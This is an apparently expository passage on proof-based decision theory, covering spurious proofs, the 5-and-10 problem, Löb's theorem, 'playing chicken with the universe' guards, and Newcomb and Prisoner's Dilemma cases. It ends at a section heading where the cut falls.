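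Let X be the statement "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". Q() searches all proofs in order and returns the first proof of X. Suppose X has a proof. Then Q() finds it, the agent checks and accepts it and returns 1, and U() returns 5. This makes X true, since the first half is correct and the second half has a false "if" part. PA can carry out this reasoning from the code, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. So Q() finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

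The argument does not depend on the number 5. In a world with more actions, one can write a Q() for any action whose payoff PA can derive from the code, and the agent will take that action. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make an agent choose arbitrary actions, so a designer has to specify more about a proof searcher than the validity of its proofs.

In the discussion under the post, Vladimir Nesov attributed the danger to Q() accepting only the spurious argument and ignoring the natural one, and to the agent acting on what Q() returns. An ordinary search would accept a proof for either action. Nesov called Q()'s selectiveness "motivated skepticism" and noted that it is enough to make the preferred proof exist, although one might have expected Q() to run forever, looking for a proof of something false.

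### The same failure by accident

Q() is hostile by design, but Slepnev thought a designer could also end up with a bad proof searcher by accident. Suppose the branch of U() that returns 10 first runs a long computation. The natural proof that the other action is best has to cover this whole computation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about as long as before, because it shows that the agent takes action 1 and so doesn't need the result of the other branch. If the searcher starts with the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time, it may reach the spurious proof first.

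Slepnev added that if the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the right choice, and the agent may choose it because of a spurious proof. A designer who tested the agent only in that case would not notice the flaw.

Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about searches that try the shortest proofs first. Replacing a simple world with one that behaves identically but is harder to predict lengthens the intended proofs but hardly lengthens the spurious ones.

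This is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary search by length goes wrong. Löb's theorem applies only if PA can prove that the agent would act on the spurious proof if one existed, and for an ordinary search this requires proving that no other usable proof comes first. In the comments on the 2012 post, orthonormal asked whether someone could rewrite U() alone so that a search by length would find a particular spurious proof first, and Slepnev did not know. gRR proposed several such worlds, but Slepnev found gaps in the arguments. gRR gave up one of these worlds after noticing that its U() would treat every agent the same way, and so did not depend on this agent's reasoning.

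A later post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, shows that short proofs can mislead an agent even when no proof searcher is hostile. It responds to a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, roughly that the consequences PA can prove most easily are the real ones. In the example, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof, no longer than n, that action 1 yields 10. Every such proof is longer than n, while PA has a short proof that action 1 yields 0, whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, although PA is consistent and one would expect action 1 to have yielded 10.

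The short proof begins by assuming that the agent takes action 1, and infers that its search must have succeeded. The post calls this "causally backwards", because the search determines the action. The same objection applies to Drescher's agent, which imagines taking action 6 and asks what must have been true for it to do so. When people wonder what would happen if they acted differently, they usually hold the past fixed and consider only the effects of the act. A material conditional doesn't have this restriction, so a proof can use one to reason from cause to effect or from effect to cause.

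### Predicting the agent from its lists

For agents with an oracle and fixed lists, Benson-Tilsen can say exactly when the failure occurs. The payoff in his model depends only on which action the agent takes, and PA can prove each action's true payoff from the code. Number the actions, and for each action i let

- u_i be the payoff that action i really leads to, and
- f_i be the first payoff on the agent's list for action i.

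Only these two numbers matter for an action, however long its list is. Suppose the agent records a payoff v ≠ u_i for action i. PA then proves both "A() = i → U() = v" and "A() = i → U() = u_i". U() cannot have two values, so PA proves A() ≠ i. PA therefore proves every payoff for action i, including the first one on the list, so the agent must have stopped there. Thus the agent always records either u_i or f_i. PA can prove this too, even where it cannot prove which of the two the agent records.

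When two recorded payoffs are equal, the agent takes the action with the higher number. Say that one payoff "beats" another if it is larger, or if they are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. Benson-Tilsen's definitions are then:

- Action k is **above** action i if u_k beats u_i. Otherwise it is below.
- Action k **dominates** action i if u_k and f_k both beat f_i.
- Action k is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

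**Theorem.** Exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes it.

Domination matters because PA can prove that the agent does not take a dominated action. Suppose k dominates i, and assume that PA proves A() ≠ i. The agent then records f_i for action i. For action k it records u_k or f_k, both of which are greater than f_i, so the agent does not take i. This argument works in PA whichever payoff the agent records for k. PA therefore proves "if A() ≠ i is provable, then A() ≠ i", and by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ i. Because PA is sound, the agent does not in fact take i.

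The other half of the definition concerns an agent that passes up a better action. Suppose it takes k although i is above k. It cannot have recorded u_i, because u_i would have beaten u_k. So it recorded f_i, and u_k beats f_i. To show that f_k also beats f_i, suppose it does not. Then PA could prove that the agent records f_i for action i, and that if A() ≠ k were provable, the agent would record f_k for action k and so not take k. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove A() ≠ k. But the agent does take k, and PA proves no falsehoods. So f_k beats f_i, and k dominates i.

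The agent therefore takes the only safe action, because any action above it is dominated by an action below, and any action below it fails to dominate some action above. Benson-Tilsen also shows how to find the safe action in a single pass, comparing each action with the best candidate so far. The agent needs an oracle, but anyone who knows the two numbers for each action can work out its choice by hand.

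### Two actions

In the 5-and-10 problem, when the actions are numbered so that ties go to action 10, action 10 is above action 5. The agent therefore takes action 5, the worse action, exactly when action 5 dominates action 10. By the definition, this happens when f_10, the first payoff the agent tries for action 10, is lower than both 5 and f_5, the first payoff it tries for action 5.

| f_5 | f_10 | Does action 5 dominate action 10? | Recorded for 5 | Recorded for 10 | Action taken |
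|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes, since 5 beats 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | No, since neither 5 nor 3 beats 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The eight-line derivation covers the row with 5 and 0. In the row with 3 and 7, both lists start with a wrong payoff, but the agent still does well. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, the agent would record 7 for action 10 and either 3 or 5 for action 5, so it would take action 10, contradicting the proof. PA therefore has no such proof, and the agent records the true payoff of 10.

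The agent records a false payoff for action 5. Here action 10 dominates action 5, because 10 and 7 are both greater than 3, so PA proves A() ≠ 5 and the agent records 3. This is harmless because it only makes the worse action look slightly worse. Demski and Garrabrant notice something similar in people. Someone who is sure to take $10 over $5 may have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve, such as "I'd have to be blind", and still take the $10.

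If both lists start with 0, the tie-break determines which action the agent takes. If ties go to action 10, the agent takes 10, because action 5's first payoff of 0 does not beat the 0 at the head of action 10's list, so action 5 does not dominate. If ties go to action 5, the agent takes 5, because its payoffs of 5 and 0 both count as beating that 0. An agent that tries payoffs from worst to best, which might seem prudent, can therefore lose half the money because of a rule that its designer added only to settle ties.

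### Three actions and partial self-knowledge

With only two actions, ruling one out tells the agent which action it takes, but the agent can also fail with much less self-knowledge. An example with three actions shows this; it is not in Benson-Tilsen's paper but follows from its definitions. Let the actions yield 5, 10 and 20, and let the agent's lists for them start with 12, 7 and 0.

| Action | True payoff | First payoff tried | Dominated by | Payoff recorded |
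|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12 | none | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | none | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | actions 5 and 10 | 0 |

The first number listed for action 20 is 0. Both numbers for action 5 (5 and 12) are greater than 0, as are both numbers for action 10 (10 and 7). Actions 5 and 10 therefore each dominate action 20, so action 20 is not safe.

Action 5 is not safe either, even though no action dominates it. To be safe, it would have to dominate both actions above it, but it does not dominate action 10 because its true payoff of 5 is less than 7.

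Action 10 is safe because it dominates action 20, the only action above it, and is not dominated by action 5, the only action below it. By the theorem, the agent takes action 10 and gets 10, although 20 was available.

If A() ≠ 20 has a proof, the agent records 0 for action 20 and at least 5 for action 5, so it does not take 20. PA proves this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves A() ≠ 20.

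PA does not prove A() ≠ 5. If it did, the agent would record 12 for action 5, 0 for action 20, and at most 10 for action 10. It would then take action 5, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA does not prove A() ≠ 10 either, because the agent takes action 10. So the agent has ruled out only action 20 and cannot tell which of the other two it will take. It compares those two correctly, using their true payoffs of 5 and 10. Its only false figure is the 0 for action 20, which was the best action.

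The first payoff listed for action 20 does not have to be right for the agent to choose well. If that list started with 8 instead of 0, neither of the other actions would dominate action 20, because the true payoff of action 5 and the 7 at the head of the list for action 10 are both below 8. The agent would then take action 20 and get 20. But a designer can pick a number like 8 only by knowing the other payoffs in advance. Benson-Tilsen proves that, without such knowledge, the agent is certain to take the best action only if every list starts with a value at least as high as any possible payoff. Starting the lists that high has much the same effect as making the agent take any action it proves it will not take.

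## Stopping the agent from proving what it will do

The agent in the 5-and-10 problem takes the wrong action only because PA can prove that it does not take the right one. Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that makes such a proof impossible. If the agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action, whatever the payoff. This would make the proof's conclusion false, and a sound system cannot prove false statements, so no such proof exists. Nesov formulated the rule in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev published it that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, with a proof that an agent following the rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

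Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls the rule a diagonal step because it resembles the standard argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program halts. If a program could predict this, another program could look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite. In the agent's case, its own formal system takes the place of the predictor. Slepnev calls the rule "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, with the agent as a driver who never swerves.

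### The agent with an oracle

In Slepnev's version the agent has a provability oracle, and the diagonal step comes before any comparison of payoffs:

```
def A():
    for a in actions:                    # the diagonal step
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    for a in actions:
        find a u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        if there is no such u: give up
    return the action with the highest u
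```

One reader doubted that the definition made sense, since a halting oracle cannot answer questions about programs that call that same oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks whether a search through all PA proofs for a given statement would ever end, and that this search is an ordinary program that doesn't call the oracle. The statement may mention A(), and PA can express what A() does because each of the oracle's answers is a claim of arithmetic that a number coding a certain proof does or does not exist.

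The proof that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem uses two lemmas. As before, action 1 is taking only the opaque box and action 2 is taking both.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

Both have intended proofs, read off the code of U().

**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose PA also proves A() = 1 → U() = 42. U() cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA proves A() ≠ 1. The diagonal step then makes the agent return an action that PA has proved it does not take. This is action 1, unless PA also proves A() ≠ 2 and the agent checks action 2 first. Either way, PA has proved something false, so if PA is sound, it does not prove A() = 1 → U() = 42. The same argument rules out any other wrong payoff for action 1 and any wrong payoff for action 2.

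If PA is sound, the diagonal step never returns anything, because any action it returned would make a theorem of PA false. The agent then runs the second loop, where the only payoffs it can find are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two. It returns 1, and U() returns 1,000,000.

The order in which the agent tries payoffs no longer matters, because each action has only one provable payoff. In the 5-and-10 problem, the derivation that led the agent to take 5 needed the step "if PA proves that the agent takes 5, then it takes 5". Suppose the guarded agent checks action 10 first. If PA proved that it takes 5, PA would also prove A() ≠ 10, and the agent would take 10. That step is no longer available, so the derivation can't use Löb's theorem to conclude that the agent takes 5.

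Slepnev notes that the proof carries over to other simple problems, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. It also holds if someone scrambles the code of U(), as long as PA can prove that the scrambled program returns the same value.

A reader of the post thought that the result refuted itself, because a proof that A() = 1 also proves that A() ≠ 2, and the agent is supposed to take any action it provably does not take. But the diagonal step responds only to proofs in PA, and PA cannot prove Lemma 2. The lemma assumes that PA is sound, so its proof belongs to a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. If a designer gave the agent set theory instead of PA, it would still take one box, but proving this would require a theory that can establish the soundness of set theory.

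### Why consistency is not enough

Lemma 2 assumes soundness, and assuming only consistency would not be enough. Let T again be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", so T is consistent but unsound. Suppose the agent uses T instead of PA and checks one-boxing before two-boxing.

If T is consistent, it does not prove A() ≠ 1. If it did, it would also prove that such a proof exists. The agent's code returns 1 when such a proof exists, so T would also prove A() = 1, contradicting its consistency.

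T does prove A() ≠ 2. Its false axiom implies that PA proves everything. Since T contains PA, T proves the false claim that every statement, including A() ≠ 1, has a proof in T. The agent's code returns 1 in the diagonal step if A() ≠ 1 has a proof in T, so T proves A() = 1, and hence A() ≠ 2.

The oracle correctly reports that there is no proof of A() ≠ 1 and that there is a proof of A() ≠ 2. The agent therefore takes both boxes, without considering any payoffs, and gets $1,000. In any problem with two or more actions, an agent that uses T takes whichever action it checks second. Commenters on Slepnev's post worked out this result while trying to extend his proof to games between different agents.

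The proof needs only 1-consistency, which is weaker than soundness. A 1-consistent system may be wrong about other things, but if it proves that a proof exists, the proof does exist. Suppose the system proves A() ≠ a for some action a, and let a be the earliest such action in the checking order. The agent's code makes it take a unless an earlier action also has such a proof. So the system proves that there is a proof of A() ≠ b for some earlier action b. By 1-consistency this proof exists, which contradicts the choice of a as the earliest. If a is the first action in the order, there is no earlier action, so the system is inconsistent.

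### A guard without an oracle

Without an oracle, no rule can make "A() ≠ a" unprovable in PA for the actions the agent does not take, because a proof can follow the agent's computation step by step. Nesov points out that the agent only needs to avoid finding such a proof before it decides.

His version requires the designer to know a length L such that every intended proof has at most L symbols. The agent first searches all proofs up to a length somewhat greater than 2L, and if one of them proves A() ≠ a for some action a, it returns a. Otherwise, it searches the proofs up to length L for payoffs and chooses the best action.

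The guard has to cover twice the length because a spurious proof and an intended proof about the same action can be combined to prove that the agent does not take it. Suppose there is a spurious proof, at most L symbols long, that action 10 pays 0, and an intended proof of similar length that it pays 10. Since U() cannot return both 0 and 10, joining the two proofs and adding a few lines gives a proof of A() ≠ 10. The combined proof is at most 2L symbols plus those few lines, so the agent finds it under the guard and takes action 10, which contradicts the proof. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, so there is no spurious proof of length L or less either, and the agent finds only true payoffs when it searches for them.

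The consistency of PA is enough to guarantee that this agent never takes an action a after finding a proof of A() ≠ a. If it did, PA could also prove A() = a by retracing the run, and would be inconsistent. This argument does not apply to the oracle agent, because PA cannot retrace a run that depends on the oracle answering no.

Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem the intended proof for action 5 has 300 symbols, the intended proof for action 10 has 400, and the joining lines take 100. Then L is 400, and the guard covers proofs of up to 900 symbols.

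| | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Supposed spurious proof that action 10 pays 0 | 350 |
| Intended proof that action 10 pays 10 | 400 |
| Lines joining the two | 100 |
| Resulting proof of A() ≠ 10 | 850 |

The resulting proof is within the guard, so the agent would take 10 and PA would be inconsistent. So there is no 350-symbol spurious proof. With a guard of only 600 symbols, the agent would not reach the refutation, and the argument would no longer rule out the spurious proof.

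The designer also has to choose L correctly. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if U() becomes harder to predict, the intended proof can grow much longer while the spurious proof stays short. Suppose the intended proof for action 10 grows from 400 symbols to 40,000 while the spurious proof stays at about 350. A guard of 900 symbols would be useless, because the refutation of action 10 would have more than 40,000.

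A commenter called endoself raised a different problem. The length of the guard is part of the agent's source code, so increasing it could also lengthen proofs about the agent, including the intended ones, and L would have to increase again. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though it doesn't in his example, where the intended proofs ignore the agent's code. The designer needs a value of L that is still an upper bound on the length of the intended proofs after the guard for that L is added. This seems harder to guarantee when the intended proof must show that another program is a copy of the agent, because that proof may have to examine the agent's code, including the guard.

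### A guard that sets its own length

Slepnev found a way to do without a fixed L, building on Nesov's idea. His agent looks for payoffs first and applies the guard afterwards:

1. Search for proofs of "A() = a → U() = u" until every action has at least one.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found, and let f(L) = 10^L. Search all proofs shorter than f(L) for a proof of "A() ≠ a", and return a if there is one.
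3. Otherwise, return the action with the best payoff found in step 1.

In the harder version of the 5-and-10 problem, the intended proof for action 10 has 40,000 symbols. Suppose that in step 1 the agent finds the intended 300-symbol proof for action 5 and a 350-symbol spurious proof that action 10 pays 0. Then L is 350, and the agent searches all proofs shorter than 10^350 symbols. The spurious proof, the intended proof for action 10 and the lines joining them form a 40,450-symbol proof that the agent doesn't take action 10, which is well within that range. The agent would then take action 10 even though PA proves that it doesn't, so if PA is consistent, the spurious proof cannot exist.

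The agent can still go wrong if an intended proof is exponentially longer than a spurious one. Slepnev expected that someone could construct a malicious world where this happens, but he had not found one. He thought this failure was unlikely in simple worlds, because a proof about U() must at least state what U() is, so L is probably greater than the length of U()'s source code.

A reader asked why f has to grow so fast, when a guard of length L + 1 already covers every spurious proof that works by first proving A() ≠ a. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 would probably be enough in practice. The fast growth mainly makes it easier to prove things about the agent. With a guard barely longer than L, the agent might act on one payoff for an action when a proof only ten symbols longer gives a different payoff. Such a small difference in length is a poor reason to trust the shorter proof.

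Unlike the oracle agent, the length-limited agents depend on how the world program is written. Rewriting U() without changing the value it returns can make the intended proofs much longer, and the argument for the guard may then fail. Slepnev accepted this dependence. Two world programs without inputs count as equivalent if they return the same number, but he did not think that equivalence made them the same decision problem.

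### When no other search order is safe

Benson-Tilsen asks whether an agent could avoid spurious proofs without the diagonal step. In his model the agent has an oracle and records the first provable payoff on each action's list, so the designer can change only the order of each list. One safe choice is to put ∞, a symbol that counts as greater than every number, first on every list. If PA proved A() ≠ a, it would also prove "A() = a → U() = ∞", and the agent would record ∞ for action a. The agent would then take an action with ∞ recorded, but PA would have proved that it does not take that action. Soundness rules this out, as it does for the diagonal step.

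If there is a highest possible payoff, it can replace ∞. An agent that goes through every list from the best payoff to the worst therefore needs no separate guard. Proof-based UDT, which also tries the best payoffs first, has much the same built-in protection.

**Corollary (Benson-Tilsen).** If the designer knows only which actions and which payoffs are possible, the agent is certain to take the best action only if every list starts with ∞ or with the least number that no payoff exceeds.

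The proof says that action k dominates action i if k's true payoff and the first payoff on k's list are both higher than the first payoff on i's list. Let i be the action whose list has the lowest first payoff, and suppose that some possible payoff y is higher than that. The designer can't rule out that another action k has true payoff y. If it does, k dominates i, so the agent never takes i. But i's true payoff might be far higher than y, in which case the agent misses the best action.

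The last step needs a possible payoff above y, and there may be none if payoffs have a maximum. Let the possible payoffs be 0, 5 and 10, let ties go to action 2, and let the lists for actions 1 and 2 start with 10 and 5, respectively. Action 1 then dominates action 2 only if it really pays 10, the maximum. Action 2 never dominates action 1. So this agent always gets the best available payoff even though one of its lists starts below the maximum. The corollary can fail only when payoffs have a maximum, and then only for lists that start one step below it.

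The corollary also depends on the model's assumptions: finitely many actions, an oracle, a known search order, and payoffs that PA can prove and that depend only on the agent's action, not on how it reasons. The model doesn't cover an agent that collects every theorem up to a length limit, or Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, which acts only on a proof that it will reach a fixed goal. Benson-Tilsen claims only "some small evidence" that an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs may have to restrict what it knows about itself.

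### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen is not entirely satisfied with the diagonal step, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". Ideally, an agent that reasons well could learn what it is about to do without harm.

Being unable to prove what it will do limits the agent less than it might seem. In the discussion under Tofly's *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, someone suggested an agent that does the opposite of whatever it is sure it will do. Tofly asked whether such an agent would ever decide anything, and the answer was that it would, but it would never prove its decision beforehand. If the agent has no oracle, the restriction ends when it acts, and a longer proof can then establish what it did.

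Nesov adds that a guarded agent can still know a great deal about what follows from each of its possible actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the diagonal step prevents PA from proving "I cooperate", but PA can still prove "if I cooperate, my twin cooperates". The agent needs only conditional statements like this to choose well. Removing all predictability would make cooperation harder, because neither program could then determine how the other's action depends on its own. Nesov suggests that controlling an event means being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given each of one's own actions.

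*Controlling Constant Programs* describes the same situation from the agent's point of view. A one-boxing agent can prove "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000", although U() does not return 1,000. Since the agent cannot derive a contradiction from A() = 2, the consequences of two-boxing look like a consistent description of a possible world. The oracle and the diagonal step guarantee this for every action a, because they ensure that PA does not prove A() ≠ a, and so PA with the extra axiom A() = a is consistent.

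Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the diagonal step. In a sound system the step never triggers an action, so the agent might delete it to save time. But deleting it changes what PA can prove about the agent. In the 5-and-10 problem, with the wrong lists, an agent without the diagonal step takes 5 instead of 10. An agent that reasons in PA also cannot prove that the step never applies, because that would amount to proving Con(PA). An inconsistent PA would prove A() ≠ a for every action a, and the step would then apply.

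### Evidence from outside

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that facts that accompany the agent's decision can defeat the rule. In its example, the agent pictures a number when, and only when, it is about to choose that number. The agent can prove from brain scans that it will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. It can also prove that if it chooses 10, it will have pictured 10. Assuming that it chooses 10 therefore implies that it pictures both 5 and 10, which is a contradiction, so the agent can prove that choosing 10 gives any payoff at all. The post claims that the diagonal step does not help, because the agent has proved what it will picture but not what it will choose. A perfect predictor's forecast can replace the mental image in this argument.

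This does not work against the rule as Slepnev and Nesov state it. The argument derives a contradiction from A() = 10, which proves A() ≠ 10, and the oracle counts any proof of that statement. A length-limited guard also works if it covers the proofs that the agent uses to establish payoffs, because the refutation of the action is about as long as the spurious proof that relies on it, or shorter.

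Outside evidence causes trouble if the agent accepts it as an axiom. Suppose the agent adds "I will take 5" to its system because a scan says so. The system now proves A() ≠ 10, so the agent takes 10, and the scan was wrong. If the agent can use a scan's result to prove that it won't take some action, the scan can't be both accurate and available to the agent before it acts. Someone who can give the agent false axioms can also control its choice, because an agent that accepts "you will not take 5" takes 5. Soundness rules this out for an agent that reasons only from PA, but an agent that learns from instruments and other people has weaker grounds for trusting everything it believes.

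*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* makes a stronger, more general objection when it calls the rule a hack that avoids one particular contradiction without defining how an agent should construct a counterfactual. In his post, Slepnev concedes that nobody can say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one.

### Changing the hypothesis instead

The diagonal step keeps the hypothesis "A() = a" and prevents PA from refuting it. One could instead choose a hypothesis that is true even for actions the agent does not take.

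Tofly proposes that the agent reason about altered copies of itself. The agent numbers its decisions, and at decision n it considers, for each action a, a copy that differs only in taking a as soon as it reaches decision n. If the agent can prove that one of these copies does best, it takes that copy's action. In the 5-and-10 problem, the copy that must take 5 gets 5 and the copy that must take 10 gets 10. Each copy really does take its action, so the agent's reasoning involves no conditional with a false "if" part, which a spurious proof would rely on.

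One reader replied that this brings back a "cartesian barrier", a clean boundary between the process that decides and everything else. The proposal has to specify which parts of the world contain the altered copy and which still contain the original. If the agent in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma imagines the altered copy only in its own place, the twin is still the original program, and its action stays the same whichever copy the agent considers. The agent therefore defects, as it would under causal decision theory, and so does its twin. To avoid this, someone has to put the altered copy in the twin's place as well, which requires already knowing that the twin is a copy.

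A reader of Slepnev's post made another suggestion, which meets the same obstacle. To work out what would happen if A() returned a, the agent would start from "A() = a" and add its other beliefs in a fixed order, dropping any that lead to a contradiction. Facts about the rest of the world would come early in the order, and the agent's source code would come last. Slepnev liked the idea of an ordering, but said that nobody knows how to separate "the world except for the agent" from a world program. Another reader proposed giving every agent a small chance of acting at random, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats as the probabilistic analogue of the diagonal step. Slepnev objected that the random actions would have to be the same in all copies of the agent.

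The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. In this theory, the agent asks what would be the case if its decision procedure gave a certain output. For every output except the one it actually gives, this means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the agent does not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Even when it is false, that statement could have been true, because there are possible agents who choose A.

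Schwarz has several worries about impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If a decision theorist reasons in that way, supposing that the theory recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. This is the problem of spurious proofs again. Using probabilities does not avoid it. If an agent stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that they refute, its probabilities no longer obey the usual rules. Schwarz also finds it unclear whether the theory's answers to other problems would have stayed the same if it had answered one problem differently.

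Schwarz's hypothesis avoids all this, but we can infer less from it about copies. Suppose a predictor examines whoever is standing in front of the boxes. If the agent were the kind that takes one box, the predictor would have seen a one-boxer and filled the opaque box, so the agent would get $1 million. Now suppose the predictor instead runs a fixed program B(), which PA can prove returns the same value as A(). If the agent were of a different kind, it would run some program other than A(), and the proof that A() and B() agree doesn't apply to that program. Unless we also suppose that the predictor's program would have been different, the prediction stays the same and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Schwarz would not regard this as a loss, since he thinks that two-boxing is rational and that a prisoner should confess even when the other prisoner is her clone.

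A participant in the discussion of the 2011 post had hoped to use the diagonal step as a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, but then saw a simpler way to get the same result, which was to replace A() throughout the world with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse. This requires someone to find every instance of A(), which is the problem that proof search was meant to solve. Researchers who want the agent to one-box would therefore lose the advantage that Soares and Fallenstein see in proof search, that nobody has to point out the copies.

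The guarded agent doesn't need to find the instances in advance, because the hypothesis "A() = a" is about the value of one program and applies wherever that program or a provable equivalent runs. But if the agent does not take a, the hypothesis is false for the ordinary natural numbers and holds only in non-standard models of arithmetic.

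## Comparing actions in worlds where arithmetic is inconsistent

PA proves exactly the statements that are true in all of its models. A theorem is true in every model where the axioms are true. Conversely, if PA does not prove a statement, then PA plus its negation is consistent and so has a model, in which the statement is false. Searching for proofs is therefore a way of comparing models. The guarded agent credits action a with payoff u exactly when U() = u in every model of PA in which A() = a.

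In the standard model, which contains only the ordinary numbers, the agent takes the action it really takes. It takes any other action only in non-standard models. The diagonal step stops PA from proving A() ≠ a for any action a, so each action happens in at least one model. But the step also affects what happens in the non-standard models, which can make a good action look bad.

### How the agent takes an action that it does not take

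Consider a guarded agent with an oracle and two actions, a and b. It first checks whether PA proves A() ≠ a, and then whether PA proves A() ≠ b. Two kinds of non-standard model matter here:

- **M₀:** PA proves a contradiction (□⊥ is true).
- **M₁:** PA does not prove a contradiction, but it proves that it does (□⊥ is false and □□⊥ is true).

The "proofs" that exist only in these models have infinitely many steps when viewed from outside the model. Models like M₁ exist because otherwise PA would prove □□⊥ → □⊥. PA would then prove □⊥ by Löb's theorem, but □⊥ is false.

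In M₀, PA proves everything, including A() ≠ a. The agent checks a first, so the diagonal step returns a.

Like the unsound theory T, PA in M₁ is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. An agent that uses T takes whichever action it checks second, and the agent in M₁ returns b for the same reason.

Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out that the converse also holds. PA proves A() ≠ a only if PA is inconsistent. It proves A() ≠ b only if it also proves that a proof of A() ≠ a exists, and hence proves its own inconsistency. So the diagonal step returns a only in models like M₀, and b only in models like M₁.

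In M₀ and M₁, the agent's action depends only on the order in which it checks the actions, not on the code of U().

In many problems these are the only models in which the agent does anything unusual. Suppose PA proves a payoff for each action, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Those proofs exist in every model. If some model also had a "proof" of a second payoff for an action, PA would refute that action there, and the diagonal step would respond. Where the diagonal step does not respond, the agent therefore finds the same payoffs as in reality and makes the same choice. So whenever it takes a different action, the diagonal step is the reason. (If PA proves no payoff for some action, there can be exceptions. The agent really gives up, but in some non-standard model it may find an infinitely long "proof" of the missing payoff and choose in the usual way.)

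In Newcomb's problem, an agent that checks one-boxing first actually takes one box. It takes two only in models like M₁, where PA "proves" that it does not take two. In such a model, the world program runs A() twice, gets 2 both times and returns 1,000. This is the right payoff for two-boxing, because the program uses only the number that A() returns. In other problems, the reason for the action can also affect the payoff.

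### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* does not specify the order in which the diagonal step checks the actions. In the comments, one reader said that the order makes no difference, because the step returns an action only if the formal system is unsound. Karl, a LessWrong contributor, had also thought this obvious, but in March 2013 he gave an example in which the order matters.

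His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two guarded agents that both use PA. They differ only in that agent A checks defection first and agent A′ checks cooperation first. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0.

In M₀ each agent takes the action it checks first, and in M₁ it takes the action it checks second. The table lists both players' actions and payoffs for two agents that check defection first, then for A against A′.

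| Model | Both check defection first | A against A′ |
|---|---|---|
| M₀ | D, D: 1 and 1 | D, C: 3 and 0 |
| M₁ | C, C: 2 and 2 | C, D: 0 and 3 |

The agents with the same order act alike in both models. PA can prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and these agents cooperate.

For A against A′, no such proofs exist. A theorem has to hold in every model, and A gets 3 for defecting in M₀, so PA cannot prove that defecting gives A any payoff other than 3. In M₁, A gets 0 for cooperating, so PA cannot prove that cooperating gives A any payoff other than 0. The same limits apply to A′.

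PA does not prove these figures either. Suppose it proved both of them for A. A would defect, since 3 is more than 0. Because PA is sound, A would really get 3, so A′ would have to cooperate. But A′ returns an action only if it has found a payoff for each of its own actions. Those payoffs would also be 3 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so A′ would defect, which is a contradiction. Therefore A lacks at least one of the payoffs it needs and returns no action. The same argument applies to A′, so neither agent returns an action, even though each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself.

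Neither agent's diagonal step ever actually returns an action, but the agents fail because each must consider what the other's diagonal step would do if PA were inconsistent.

Slepnev replied that he had claimed the result only for identical agents. He also asked whether an agent should cooperate with an innocently modified version of itself when it cannot prove that the other will cooperate too. A participant suggested changing the diagonal step so that the agent goes through PA's theorems one by one and takes the first action that a theorem rules out. Karl answered that two such agents would be safe only if PA could prove that, if it rules out actions for both, it rules out the same action first for each. If their lists of theorems differ too much, the original problem returns.

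Another suggestion was to drop the diagonal step and give the agent a more powerful oracle. The agent would collect every provable lower bound on each action's payoff, choose the action with the highest bound, and report an error if there was no highest bound. Karl showed that this agent always reports an error. Suppose PA proves that it will. PA then proves that the agent takes none of its actions, so every lower bound is provable for every action. There is then no highest bound, so the agent reports an error. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent reports an error.

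Karl concluded more generally that, whatever the agent's design, PA has a model in which every statement has a proof. PA cannot prove anything false in that model, so what happens there limits what the agent can learn about its options.

### An action that pays only if it was possible

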